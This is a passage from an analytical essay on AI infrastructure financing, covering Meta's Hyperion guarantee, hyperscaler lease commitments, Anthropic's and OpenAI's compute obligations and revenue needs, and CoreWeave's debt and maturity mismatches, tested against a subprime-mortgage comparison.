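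The appraisal is a weak reason for adding nothing to Meta's debt. A homeowner who owes $250,000 on a house worth $300,000, and who must cover the shortfall if it sells for less than the loan, could repay the loan in full by selling today but still has a mortgage. Meta's guarantee on Hyperion puts it in much the same position, except that Meta can leave only on certain dates and, as a part-owner, would keep only a fifth of any gain.

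Meta could leave Hyperion at no cost if its own plans changed while other companies were desperate for data centres, which is a real advantage over an ordinary twenty-year lease. But if demand for AI fell everywhere, Meta would have the most reason to leave just when the campus was worth least, and leaving would no longer be cheap. The exit therefore protects Meta against its own mistakes but does very little against an industry-wide bust, which is the risk at issue in the subprime comparison. For that comparison, Hyperion is best counted as a Meta debt of about $27 billion, with the campus as collateral.

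Meta could also afford the guarantee, as its $31.1 billion of cash and equivalents in March 2026 exceeded the guarantee's maximum cost. The number of similar promises Meta and its rivals have made since is a bigger concern than Hyperion's size.

### Counting what balance sheets leave out

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements call the obligations of vehicles like Hyperion's "shadow borrowing", meaning promises that work like debt but sit mostly outside company balance sheets. They worry that guarantees and refinancing could pass losses from one institution to another. Nobody publishes a complete count of shadow borrowing, and the closest figure is the total for uncommenced leases.

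Moody's found that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to $662 billion in future rent on leases that had not begun by the end of 2025. This total is undiscounted and excludes $307 billion on leases that had begun. Later counts in Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026), in *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, and in Sean's reading of the latest filings use the same basic definition.

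| Date of count | Uncommenced leases, five hyperscalers | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $231 billion | Moody's |
| End of 2025 | $662 billion | Moody's |
| March 2026 | above $700 billion | Bloomberg |
| August 2026 | about $1.09 trillion | 中财网 |
| November 2026 | about $1.3 trillion | Sean |

The total has almost doubled in less than a year. In August it was nearly four times the $285 billion of lease liabilities the companies had already recorded.

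Meta accounts for a good part of the rise. Its figure was about $104 billion at the end of 2025 and $183 billion in March 2026, according to its quarterly note on *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). It reached $279 billion in June, as BTW Media reported, and $356 billion in September. Most of the last increase came from about $68 billion of leases that Meta signed in July, which start in 2027 and 2028 and run for 18 to 20 years. These leases look much more like ordinary debt than Hyperion's four-year leases do.

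The total is too high in one way, because it includes rent due in 2045 without discounting it. Using the 62 per cent figure from the earlier example, $1.3 trillion of twenty-year leases would become about $810 billion of recorded liabilities. The reduction would be larger for longer leases.

The figure is also too low because it counts Hyperion at only $12.3 billion. The bonds Hyperion supports are worth more than twice as much, and twenty years at the same rent would cost Meta about $62 billion. Any other lease with a short first term and a guarantee is understated in the same way, but the footnotes don't give enough detail to show how many there are.

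### Why the trillions mix unlike things

Much larger totals appeared in the second half of 2026. In late October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at the five hyperscalers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* that this consists of $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Two months earlier, KBRA's *AI Credit* (2026) gave a total of about $3.2 trillion, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024.

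The two results match only by accident. KBRA, a credit rating agency, covered seven companies, adding the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, and included the most each could owe on its guarantees. Bloomberg covered five and left out their existing leases and debts. A third count, by Morgan Stanley, came to $2.8 trillion in August, with $1.1 trillion of leases at the five hyperscalers and $1.7 trillion of purchases at all seven.

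Adding chipmakers' obligations to those of their customers probably counts some of the money twice. When Microsoft orders chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders the memory to build them, both orders go into the total, though the price of the chips already includes the memory. Something similar happens if Meta rents capacity from a cloud company that leases its own building.

The companies' figures are not comparable with one another either. Alphabet reported $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. It counts some supply agreements at the maximum the contract allows, and its total includes about $122 billion of mainly open purchase orders. Amazon and Meta count contracts with variable terms at the minimum. Amazon's figures are $160 billion for property and equipment and $95 billion for energy, software and digital content. Alphabet may well have committed to more than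 Amazon, but the gap of more than three to one reflects differences in counting as much as differences in commitments.

Some of these purchases have little to do with AI. Alphabet and Amazon include payments for content such as films and music, and Meta includes consumer hardware from its Reality Labs division. Others are already included in capital spending plans. Alphabet has $213 billion of commitments due within twelve months, close to the $205 billion maximum it planned for capital spending in 2026. That money is mostly next year's construction budget, already under contract, so adding it to a forecast of capital spending would count it twice.

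KBRA itself recommends separating fixed and debt-like obligations from agreements to buy capacity or supplies, and both from guarantees that may never cost anything. On that basis, the uncommenced leases, at about $810 billion, are the firmest part of the $3.2 trillion total, and roughly a quarter of it. Take-or-pay contracts for energy and computing are also debt-like, but the companies do not report them separately. A fair estimate of debt-like obligations would be well above a quarter of the total and probably well below all of it.

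Gross commitments can matter even when they aren't debt. A company that has promised its next five years' cash to suppliers cannot easily cut spending in a slump, and, as Moody's points out, it cannot sell or borrow against buildings it leases.

### Leverage with and without the promises

At the end of 2025 Moody's put the $662 billion of uncommenced leases at 113 per cent of the five companies' adjusted debt. That implies adjusted debt of about $590 billion, which already includes commenced leases. Counting 62 per cent of the value of the uncommenced leases as debt would have raised the total by about 70 per cent.

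The same calculation for November 2026 gives a larger increase. The leases would add about $810 billion, roughly what the companies owed at the end of 2025 plus all the bonds they have sold since, so their debt would about double if every lease began immediately. Most of these leases will begin over several years, and the buildings should bring in revenue once they open, but the debt will remain even if they don't.

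Most of the group could tolerate a doubling of leverage. KBRA found that six of its seven companies had lease-adjusted leverage below 1.5, meaning their debt was less than 1.5 times annual earnings before depreciation and similar charges, so doubling it would leave them below 3. The exception is presumably Oracle, which S&P has downgraded. S&P expects Oracle's leverage to be around 4.5 in its 2027 fiscal year, according to PPC Land.

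The table compares each company's uncommenced leases with its annual operating cash flow. Microsoft's cash flow is from its latest fiscal year, while Amazon's and Alphabet's are from the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four. Meta's is based on the first quarter, which makes its ratio a little less reliable. Moody's top rating is Aaa, followed by Aa, A and Baa, and the numbers 1, 2 and 3 mark steps within each of those lower three.

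| Company | Uncommenced leases | Years of operating cash flow | Moody's rating and outlook, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329 billion (June 2026) | 1.8 | Aaa, stable |
| Alphabet | $131 billion (September) | 0.8 | Aa2, stable |
| Meta | $356 billion (September) | 2.8 | Aa3, stable |
| Amazon | $165 billion (September) | 1.0 | A1, positive |
| Oracle | $260 billion (reported by August) | not comparable | Baa2, negative |

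Oracle's commitments on leases that had not yet started were nearly seven times the lease liabilities it had already recorded, by far the heaviest load for a company with its credit rating. Its cash flow is now hard to compare with the other companies' because customers pay it for some capacity in advance.

Meta is the most interesting of the stronger companies because its leverage depends so much on which obligations count as debt. In March 2026 its accounts showed $86.8 billion of debt and $243.7 billion of shareholders' equity, so debt was 26 per cent of the total. Counting 62 per cent of its uncommenced leases at that date as debt would have added about $114 billion and raised the share to 45 per cent. Those leases have nearly doubled since then.

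Measured against Meta's market value, $1.47 trillion at the time, the increase looks much smaller, from 6 to 12 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but market value is a better guide to whether Meta could raise money today. Book value is the safer measure if the worry is a crash in AI shares, which would shrink market value just as the rent came due.

On October 30, 2026, S&P kept Meta's rating at AA- but lowered the outlook from stable to negative, which means a downgrade is possible within about two years. According to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026), S&P did this mainly because it thinks Meta is less able than its peers to earn money from AI and because it cannot tell how long the heavy spending will last. S&P expects Meta's capital spending to rise from about $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027.

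S&P's measure of Meta's leverage, which adjusts debt for leases and cash among other things, was about 0.1 in 2025. If AI earns less than expected, S&P thinks leverage could reach 1.1 in 2027, above its limit of 1.0 for an AA- rating. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *标普将Meta评级展望调至负面，维持AA-评级并称其AI创收能力弱于同行* that S&P may cut the rating if it expects leverage to stay above 1.0 and free cash flow to remain negative after 2028. S&P also said the $356 billion of future leases weigh on Meta's credit. Debt of about one year's earnings is still modest, and a one-step cut would leave Meta far above the lowest investment grade. Meta's problem is how fast its leverage could rise, roughly tenfold in two years.

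S&P Global Ratings expected all six companies it classes as hyperscalers to spend more than they earn in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029 (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026). The six include Microsoft, which still had cash to spare in its latest results. Much of the rent will therefore start to come due while these companies are already borrowing to build.

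## When the payments fall due, and what revenue they need

Subprime borrowers knew the date of their reset when they signed the loan. AI companies usually know roughly how much their payments will rise, but not exactly when, because the payments start when something is delivered, such as a finished building, a rack of working chips or a block of cloud capacity. The first premise of the subprime comparison is that payments rise on a schedule already set, so both the amounts and the dates need to be checked.

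### What starts the payments

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a typical order of events at the Lake Mariner campus in New York State, which will house some of Anthropic's chips. The developer, TeraWulf, set up companies that borrowed $3.2 billion to build it. Fluidstack, a cloud company, has agreed to rent the space and supply it to Anthropic. Each time TeraWulf delivers a building, Fluidstack starts paying rent on it under a ten-year lease, which it can extend twice by five years. If a building is six months late, the rent starts six months late, but interest on the debt is still due.

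The chips arrive on a separate schedule. The Apollo and Blackstone vehicle buying chips for Anthropic borrows its $35 billion in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. It should have drawn about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its rent rises in small steps as they are delivered. If the rent repaid all the debt over those five years at about 6 per cent interest, it would reach roughly $8 billion a year once every rack was in place.

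Cloud contracts work similarly. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). A take-or-pay contract protects a supplier if its customer changes its mind, but not if the supplier has no capacity to deliver.

In September 2026, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that it had agreed to lease and that forms part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. Force majeure clauses excuse a party when events outside its control get in the way. Local opposition had slowed the work, and the state land commissioner had rejected part of the plans. Peck (2026) stresses in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* that the notice does not cancel the lease and only reserves Oracle's right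 to pay later. Oracle says the project is on schedule. About twenty banks had lent some $18 billion in reliance on Oracle's promise, so late payments would hurt them.

Such delays are common. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large American projects that were delayed, withdrawn or officially blocked in 2026. Michael Parekh (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, writes in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that Bernstein analysts thought only about 35 per cent of the planned pipeline was credible. Many step-ups will therefore come later than planned, and some will never come. This gives the payer more time to grow its revenue. But large campuses take years to build, so a lab that signs for one at the height of a boom may start paying in 2028 or 2029 even if demand has fallen by then.

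Most hyperscalers can afford these payments. In one quarter of 2026, Meta's operations produced ten times the yearly rent it will owe on Hyperion. If AI disappointed, Meta could still pay the rent from its advertising business. The second premise, that the payer needs very fast growth or new money, applies much more to the labs.

### An imaginary lab

A lab's ability to pay its suppliers is sensitive to how fast its revenue grows and when. For example, a hypothetical lab has revenue of $50 billion this year and owes its suppliers $90 billion next year and $150 billion the year after.

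| Revenue growth | Revenue next year | Gap | Revenue the year after | Gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | $100 billion | none | $200 billion | none | none |
| 50 per cent a year | $75 billion | $15 billion | $112.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $52.5 billion |
| Doubles, but starting a year late | $50 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion | $90 billion |

Growth of 50 per cent a year would be high for most companies, but this lab needs 80 per cent to meet both payments. The late lab has the largest gap, even though its managers were wrong only about when revenue would double. In the third year it would earn $200 billion, enough to meet its payments easily if they stayed at $150 billion, so somebody should be willing to lend it the $90 billion. But at the end of the first year its revenue has not grown at all, and a lender can't easily tell whether the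 growth is delayed or has ended.

These figures leave out salaries, marketing and all other costs. If those took 40% of revenue, even the lab whose revenue doubled every year would be $30 billion short in both years.

### Anthropic's signed payments

The best evidence about a real lab comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, and from its later amendments. By November 10 Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expected $70.7 billion to fall due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The rest of the table is calculated by subtraction, assuming that the $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion.

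| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra, a pace of about $39 billion a year. From that level, its yearly bill is on course to rise by about 80 per cent, and then by roughly two-thirds more. By comparison, the subprime household's payment rose by 41 per cent. The fall in contracted payments after 2030 is a poor guide to Anthropic's costs in the 2030s, because the company has not yet signed most of the contracts it would need then.

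Part of the bill is avoidable, and how much depends on the contract. The table below combines the amounts given by Sean and by the analyst Nick Patience with the dates that the investment firm InterCapital had collected by June. The SpaceX amount is an inference. According to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic had promised at least $389.9 billion to four companies, and subtracting the shares of Google, Amazon and Microsoft leaves about $114 billion for SpaceX.

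| Supplier | Amount | When payments run | What is known about leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | Main chip deal runs from 2027 to 2031 | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses nothing |
| SpaceX | about $114 billion | Began in May 2026 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one contract and March 2027 on the other |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Ten years from 2026 | Same as Google |
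| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | As capacity arrives | Same as Google |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | After a West Virginia campus opens | Anthropic can leave if the campus is late |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | As capacity arrives | Anthropic may end the contract because Lambda missed a lease deadline |

The SpaceX contracts are the easiest for Anthropic to end. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the deal in May was for $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion up to May 2029. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) describes an expansion by October to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which also moved the first possible notice date from August 2026 to January 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would be out of both contracts by the end of May 2027 and would have paid SpaceX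 less than $25 billion from October onwards.

SpaceX can end the agreement on the same terms, and Elon Musk wrote in May, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." Anthropic might lose this capacity before its replacement opens (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on a supplier finding finance, buildings or permits, or come with a right to terminate. Cape Fear Advisors show the SpaceX contracts separately. If the $900.9 billion includes both the SpaceX contracts and the $213.8 billion, Anthropic could end up not paying about a third of it. Suppliers find it hardest to raise money in an AI slump, so the conditional contracts would tend to lapse just when Anthropic wanted less capacity. They offer almost no relief in the first year, though, because Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion to fall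 due by September 2027.

### Whether Anthropic's revenue can cover them

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due under its contracts over the following year. Without growth, Anthropic would have no revenue left to pay staff.

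Anthropic's other costs came to about $7.7 billion in the quarter, judging from its operating loss of $567 million. If they stayed there, it would need about $102 billion of revenue over the year to break even, or growth of about 17 per cent a quarter. If they grew in step with revenue, it would need about $129 billion, or growth of 27 per cent a quarter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put its third-quarter growth at about 45 per cent, and thought even that was "not good growth" by Anthropic's standards (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Both break-even estimates are pessimistic in one respect, because they include about $2 billion of charges for matching charitable donations, as well as pay in shares, which uses no cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of 2026.

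Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz. Its shares sold for $83 each and began trading on November 19. The public sale raised about $81.3 billion, and a separate private placement brought the total above $100 billion. In early December the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, slightly below its $1.5 trillion value at listing.

Suppose Anthropic has $200 billion to spend and its revenue stops growing today. It would be about $34 billion short in the first year. Higher average bills would then raise the shortfall to about $80 billion a year, so the money would last until roughly the end of 2029. This estimate is crude because it assumes that payments come evenly and that Anthropic cuts nothing. Still, although Anthropic needs growth to justify its contracts, it could survive next year without it, just as a subprime household with three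 years of payments in the bank would not have needed to refinance on its reset date.

Anthropic's weak point is that little of its income is certain. Businesses paying for what they use brought in about 80 per cent of first-half revenue, Kahn reports, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to about 15 per cent of the payments it owes in the year from October. This is a maturity mismatch, meaning that a company's payments fall due over a different period from its contracted income. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, though it expects its growth rate to decline.

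Anthropic is trying to narrow the mismatch by offering large customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. This makes its revenue more dependable but smaller. It also offers little protection if a customer goes bankrupt or refuses to renew, and most of Anthropic's own commitments run for much longer than its customers' contracts are likely to.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI, which is still private, has published nothing comparable, and most of what outsiders know comes from leaked presentations. Its largest contracts to become public in 2025 were with Oracle, for about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027, according to The Wall Street Journal; Microsoft, for $250 billion of cloud services; and Amazon, for $38 billion over seven years. The companies may have changed the terms since, and little is known about how OpenAI could leave any of these contracts.

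Newer contracts are also hard to date, because some of the data centres they cover have yet to be funded. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, according to Parekh. By October 2026 it had not finished any data centres and needed $174 billion of capital to deliver what it had promised, so it is unclear when OpenAI will start paying.

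In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation from the same month gave $856 billion for computing and infrastructure together, and infrastructure may account for some of that last increase. OpenAI's figures include plans as well as signed contracts, so it could presumably still drop some of the spending. Because Anthropic's $451.6 billion up to 2030 consists of obligations it has already taken on, comparing the two labs' totals is a poor way to tell which has promised more.

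In the July presentation, which the Financial Times obtained, OpenAI also projected that it would spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion shortfall it projected in May (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Compute spending could rise while the shortfall shrank because partners pay for much of the construction. OpenAI expected revenue of $350 billion in 2030.

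OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (December 1, 2026). If OpenAI's $278 billion total for 2026 to 2030 still stands, it would burn the remaining $193 billion from 2028 to 2030. That averages $64 billion a year, so the heaviest cash burn would come after 2027.

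Revenue is growing too, though unevenly. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, or about $13.5 billion including stock-based pay, so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected nearly $13 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter. That would be a healthy rise from the third, but The Wall Street Journal reported that annualized revenue, the latest pace projected over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely moved in two months. Both reports can be true if most of the growth came in late summer.

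| | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expected revenue | $35 billion | $105 billion | $350 billion |
| OpenAI's expected cash burn | $45 billion | $40 billion | not reported |

The 2027 forecast is the hardest to meet. To bring in $105 billion that year, OpenAI's annualized revenue would have to grow by about 11 per cent every month, from $50 billion to about $175 billion by December. If it stayed at $50 billion and OpenAI cut no spending, the company would burn $95 billion in cash that year instead of $40 billion. OpenAI had more than $100 billion at the end of September, so one flat year would use up nearly all of it. After 2027, the target requires growth of about 50 per cent a year, the rate that left the imaginary lab $52.5 billion short.

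Even if OpenAI meets its revenue forecasts, it will need money from investors and lenders. If revenue rose smoothly through its three forecasts, it would total about $880 billion over the five years. That is only slightly more than the $856 billion OpenAI plans to spend on computing and infrastructure, so new funding would have to cover nearly all its other costs. OpenAI expects to lose $233 billion from 2027 to 2030, and after using the cash it already holds, it would still need to raise well over $100 billion.

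Funding is getting harder to find. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given investors extra time to join a scaled-back $20 billion funding round, which valued the company at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI plans to borrow but still has no credit rating. It has also pushed its share listing into 2027, according to *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026). One investor in both labs told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

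So the second premise is plainly true of OpenAI and only partly true of Anthropic. The two forecasts also have to come true together. OpenAI wants $105 billion in revenue in 2027, and Anthropic needs between $102 billion and $129 billion over nearly the same period. Their combined revenue is running at about $118 billion a year, so it has to roughly double while they compete for many of the same customers.

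### Too little capacity, or too much

Labs sign contracts that leave so little room for error because they have to order capacity years before they know how many customers they will have. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the company buys too little, its customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not earn enough to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand falls short.

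Since then Anthropic has suffered more from buying too little capacity. In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience quotes, 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Google's Gemini. Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at higher prices in the third quarter, which was the main reason its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. At the old ratio it would have spent about $1.7 billion less for the same revenue.

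That is an unpleasant cost, but no company worth $1.4 trillion fails over $1.7 billion a quarter. Buying too much can be fatal. A simple calculation from inventory theory, the study of how much stock a business should hold, shows how much weight Amodei's rule gives to this difference. Suppose a dollar of computing earns *m* dollars if customers use it and nothing if they don't. One more dollar of capacity is worth buying as long as the chance that customers will use it is greater than

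1/*m*.

If a dollar of computing earns $1.72 (*m* = 1.72), the lab should keep buying until the chance of needing more capacity falls to 58 per cent, which leaves it with too much in 42 per cent of possible futures. Planning for the 10th percentile leaves it with too much in only 10 per cent, which would maximise profit only if a dollar of computing earned $1.11. The true return is probably even further above $1.11, because Anthropic's $1.72 includes the computing it uses for research, which earns nothing immediately. However, the formula treats a bad year as an ordinary loss, and a lab that cannot pay its suppliers may not survive. Giving up some expected profit to avoid that seems sensible.

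The rule depends on an accurate forecast. Amodei described it before Anthropic's revenue multiplied and before the company signed most of the contracts above. After seeing revenue grow more than twelvefold in a year, managers may well raise their estimate of a bad outcome, and outsiders can't check where Anthropic now puts its 10th percentile. To break even under its present contracts, Anthropic needs revenue to roughly double within a year, which would be a very optimistic "bad case" at almost any other company.

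Uncertainty about prices makes the forecast even harder. Anthropic warned investors that it may have to cut its prices for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. If it halved them, customers would have to use four times as many tokens for revenue to double. Some of that extra use would need more computing, so a price war could leave a lab short of money and capacity at the same time.

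Labs have some slack because they use much of their computing for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent far more on computing for research and future models than on serving customers. With enough demand, a lab in trouble could use its research machines to serve paying customers without buying more. In a slump that demand would be missing, and a lab that stopped its research would still owe its suppliers for the idle machines.

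### How a lab can bargain

A household that could not pay its subprime mortgage had very little bargaining power, because the bank or fund that owned the loan owned thousands of others and losing one borrower made no difference to it. The labs have more, because their suppliers are few and large, and several of them would be in serious trouble without the labs.

Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer, according to Bloomberg. Microsoft and Anthropic make up about 85 per cent of Nscale's contracts, and OpenAI accounts for most of SB Energy's. A supplier that depends heavily on one or two customers has good reason to accept later or smaller payments, especially in a glut, when it could not rent the same chips to anyone else at the original price. A lab's bargaining position is therefore strongest in an industry-wide slump. Meta's right to leave Hyperion, by contrast, is worth least in a slump,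 when other companies want to leave their data centres too.

Some suppliers are also shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon had put $8.0 billion into Anthropic by 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. Amazon has also promised Anthropic a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing, in the spring of 2029. Anthropic can therefore borrow more at about the time its new bills arrive. No subprime lender offered households anything like this. Amazon also has reason to be patient, because it would lose both an investment and a customer if Anthropic failed.

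Contracts can change, as Anthropic and SpaceX's did when they rewrote it within five months. But demand was booming and the new contract was larger, so this is weak evidence of what a supplier would concede in a bad year. Google and Microsoft also sell AI services that compete with the labs', and SpaceX owns xAI. These suppliers might prefer winning a struggling lab's customers to collecting its payments.

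A supplier that grants a concession must still pay its own bills in full, so some suppliers can afford much larger concessions than others. A developer like TeraWulf, whose project lenders expect to be repaid from the rent, can afford far less than Amazon. Oracle can also afford far less, because it is borrowing heavily to build for OpenAI.

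## Refinancing: Oracle, CoreWeave and the credit stress of autumn 2026

Oracle and CoreWeave both borrowed heavily to build for labs, so they can't easily let a lab pay late, and they need lenders almost as much as they need customers. The third premise of the subprime comparison is that new money can stop. Investors became much less willing to fund either company in the autumn of 2026, so those months are the best test of the premise so far.

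Refinancing risk is the risk that a borrower cannot replace a loan when it falls due, or can do so only at an interest rate it cannot afford. A common cause is maturity mismatch. For example, a neocloud might rent a data hall for 15 years at $100 million a year, take a five-year loan to fill it with chips, and sign a customer for three years. If the customer leaves after year three, the neocloud still owes two years of loan payments and $1.2 billion of rent. If the customer renews on the same terms, the mismatch causes no loss. Banks have a mismatch too, since they lend for decades with money that depositors can withdraw at short notice.

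Developers often have the opposite mismatch. A building can earn rent for decades, but the first loan may cover only construction and the first few years, after which the developer must refinance with a longer one. If many of these loans fall due at about the same time, the industry faces a "maturity wall". Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a research group, warned about this in 2025 but was less worried by the summer of 2026, as he explains in PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026). Lenders had begun to offer single loans that cover both construction and the building's working life, and the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus run until 2049. But such loans require a tenant as strong as Meta, and Arun thought everything below the hyperscalers was more fragile than it looked.

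### CoreWeave's mismatches

CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds in this story, signs long leases on buildings and sells the computing capacity for much shorter periods.

| What CoreWeave has signed | How long it runs |
|---|---|
| Leases on data centres | 12 to 15 years, and sometimes longer |
| Its long customer contracts | Four to five years |
| Customer contracts behind its August 2026 loan | About three years on average |
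| The August 2026 loan | About five years |
| Bonds it sold in April 2026 | Until 2031 |

The lease and long-contract figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan* (2026). Parekh cites a New York Times estimate that CoreWeave has $72 billion of liabilities for operating 51 data centres. He says some investors compare the company to WeWork, which took long leases on offices, rented out desks for short periods and went bankrupt in 2023.

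CoreWeave rejects the comparison with WeWork, and I think it is mostly right to. A four-year contract is much safer than a monthly desk rental, and CoreWeave describes 98 per cent of its revenue as take-or-pay. But CoreWeave relies on a few huge customers, whereas WeWork had many small ones. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) puts Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue at 67 per cent, and CoreWeave's annual report names Microsoft as a competitor. The dependence is shrinking, with the top customer's share of revenue falling to 40 per cent in the first half of 2026. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, no customer accounted for more than 35 per cent of contracted future revenue, compared with 85 per cent at the start of 2025.

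The August loan is the clearest example of debt that outlasts the contracts behind it. CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against customer contracts averaging about three. CoreWeave says the contracts behind its earlier loans of this type lasted until the debt matured. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, compares the August loan with CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan from May. Moody's and Fitch gave both loans the same ratings, but the August loan costs 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate and the May loan 4.5. Global Data Center Hub attributes the extra point to the two-year gap between the August loan and its contracts.

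That is plausible but hard to prove, because CoreWeave had also taken on much more debt and the customers were different. Even if it is right, one point a year comes to at most 5 per cent of the loan over five years. The lenders evidently expected somebody to rent the chips in years four and five.

CoreWeave's best defence of the gap is the high price of shorter contracts. In November it told analysts that these bring in more than $40 million a year per megawatt, compared with $20 million to $25 million for four- and five-year contracts. At $40 million a year, a three-year contract would earn $120 million per megawatt, about as much as a five-year contract earns in total. If the contracts behind the August loan pay similar rates, the lenders could recover most of their money before the gap begins. But those prices reflect a shortage of chips, and nobody knows whether it will last until the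 contracts come up for renewal.

### Where the debt sits

CoreWeave has borrowed mostly through subsidiaries for particular groups of customers, and through its parent company. Customers pay into the account of the subsidiary that serves them, which is used first to pay the subsidiary's loan, and the parent receives what is left. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, read the seven loan agreements and found that the loans cover 60 to 90 per cent of equipment costs. The parent must pay the rest, plus the interest on its own bonds and the company's overheads. It also guarantees nearly all the subsidiaries' loans.

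The subsidiaries have so far worked as intended, repaying $1.06 billion on the three oldest loans in the third quarter of 2026. But the parent has borrowed much more than they have. CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, of which $8.0 billion was in the subsidiaries and $14.5 billion came from the parent's bonds and convertible notes (bonds that investors can exchange for shares). The parent's bonds and notes are unsecured, so no particular chips or contracts back them.

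One of the loan agreements would also make it hard for CoreWeave to help a struggling customer. If CoreWeave agreed to cut or shorten certain contracts, the loan's repayments would stay the same unless the lenders agreed to lower them. The parent company, which has the least money to spare, would have to cover the difference.

### The October fall

Few investors seemed to mind CoreWeave's borrowing and spending in the summer. The company reported that it raised more than $10 billion from unsecured and convertible bonds from April to June and ended June with $35.6 billion of debt. Its shares rose 19 per cent in a day in August, after it announced that it had spent almost $6 billion more cash than it generated in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026).

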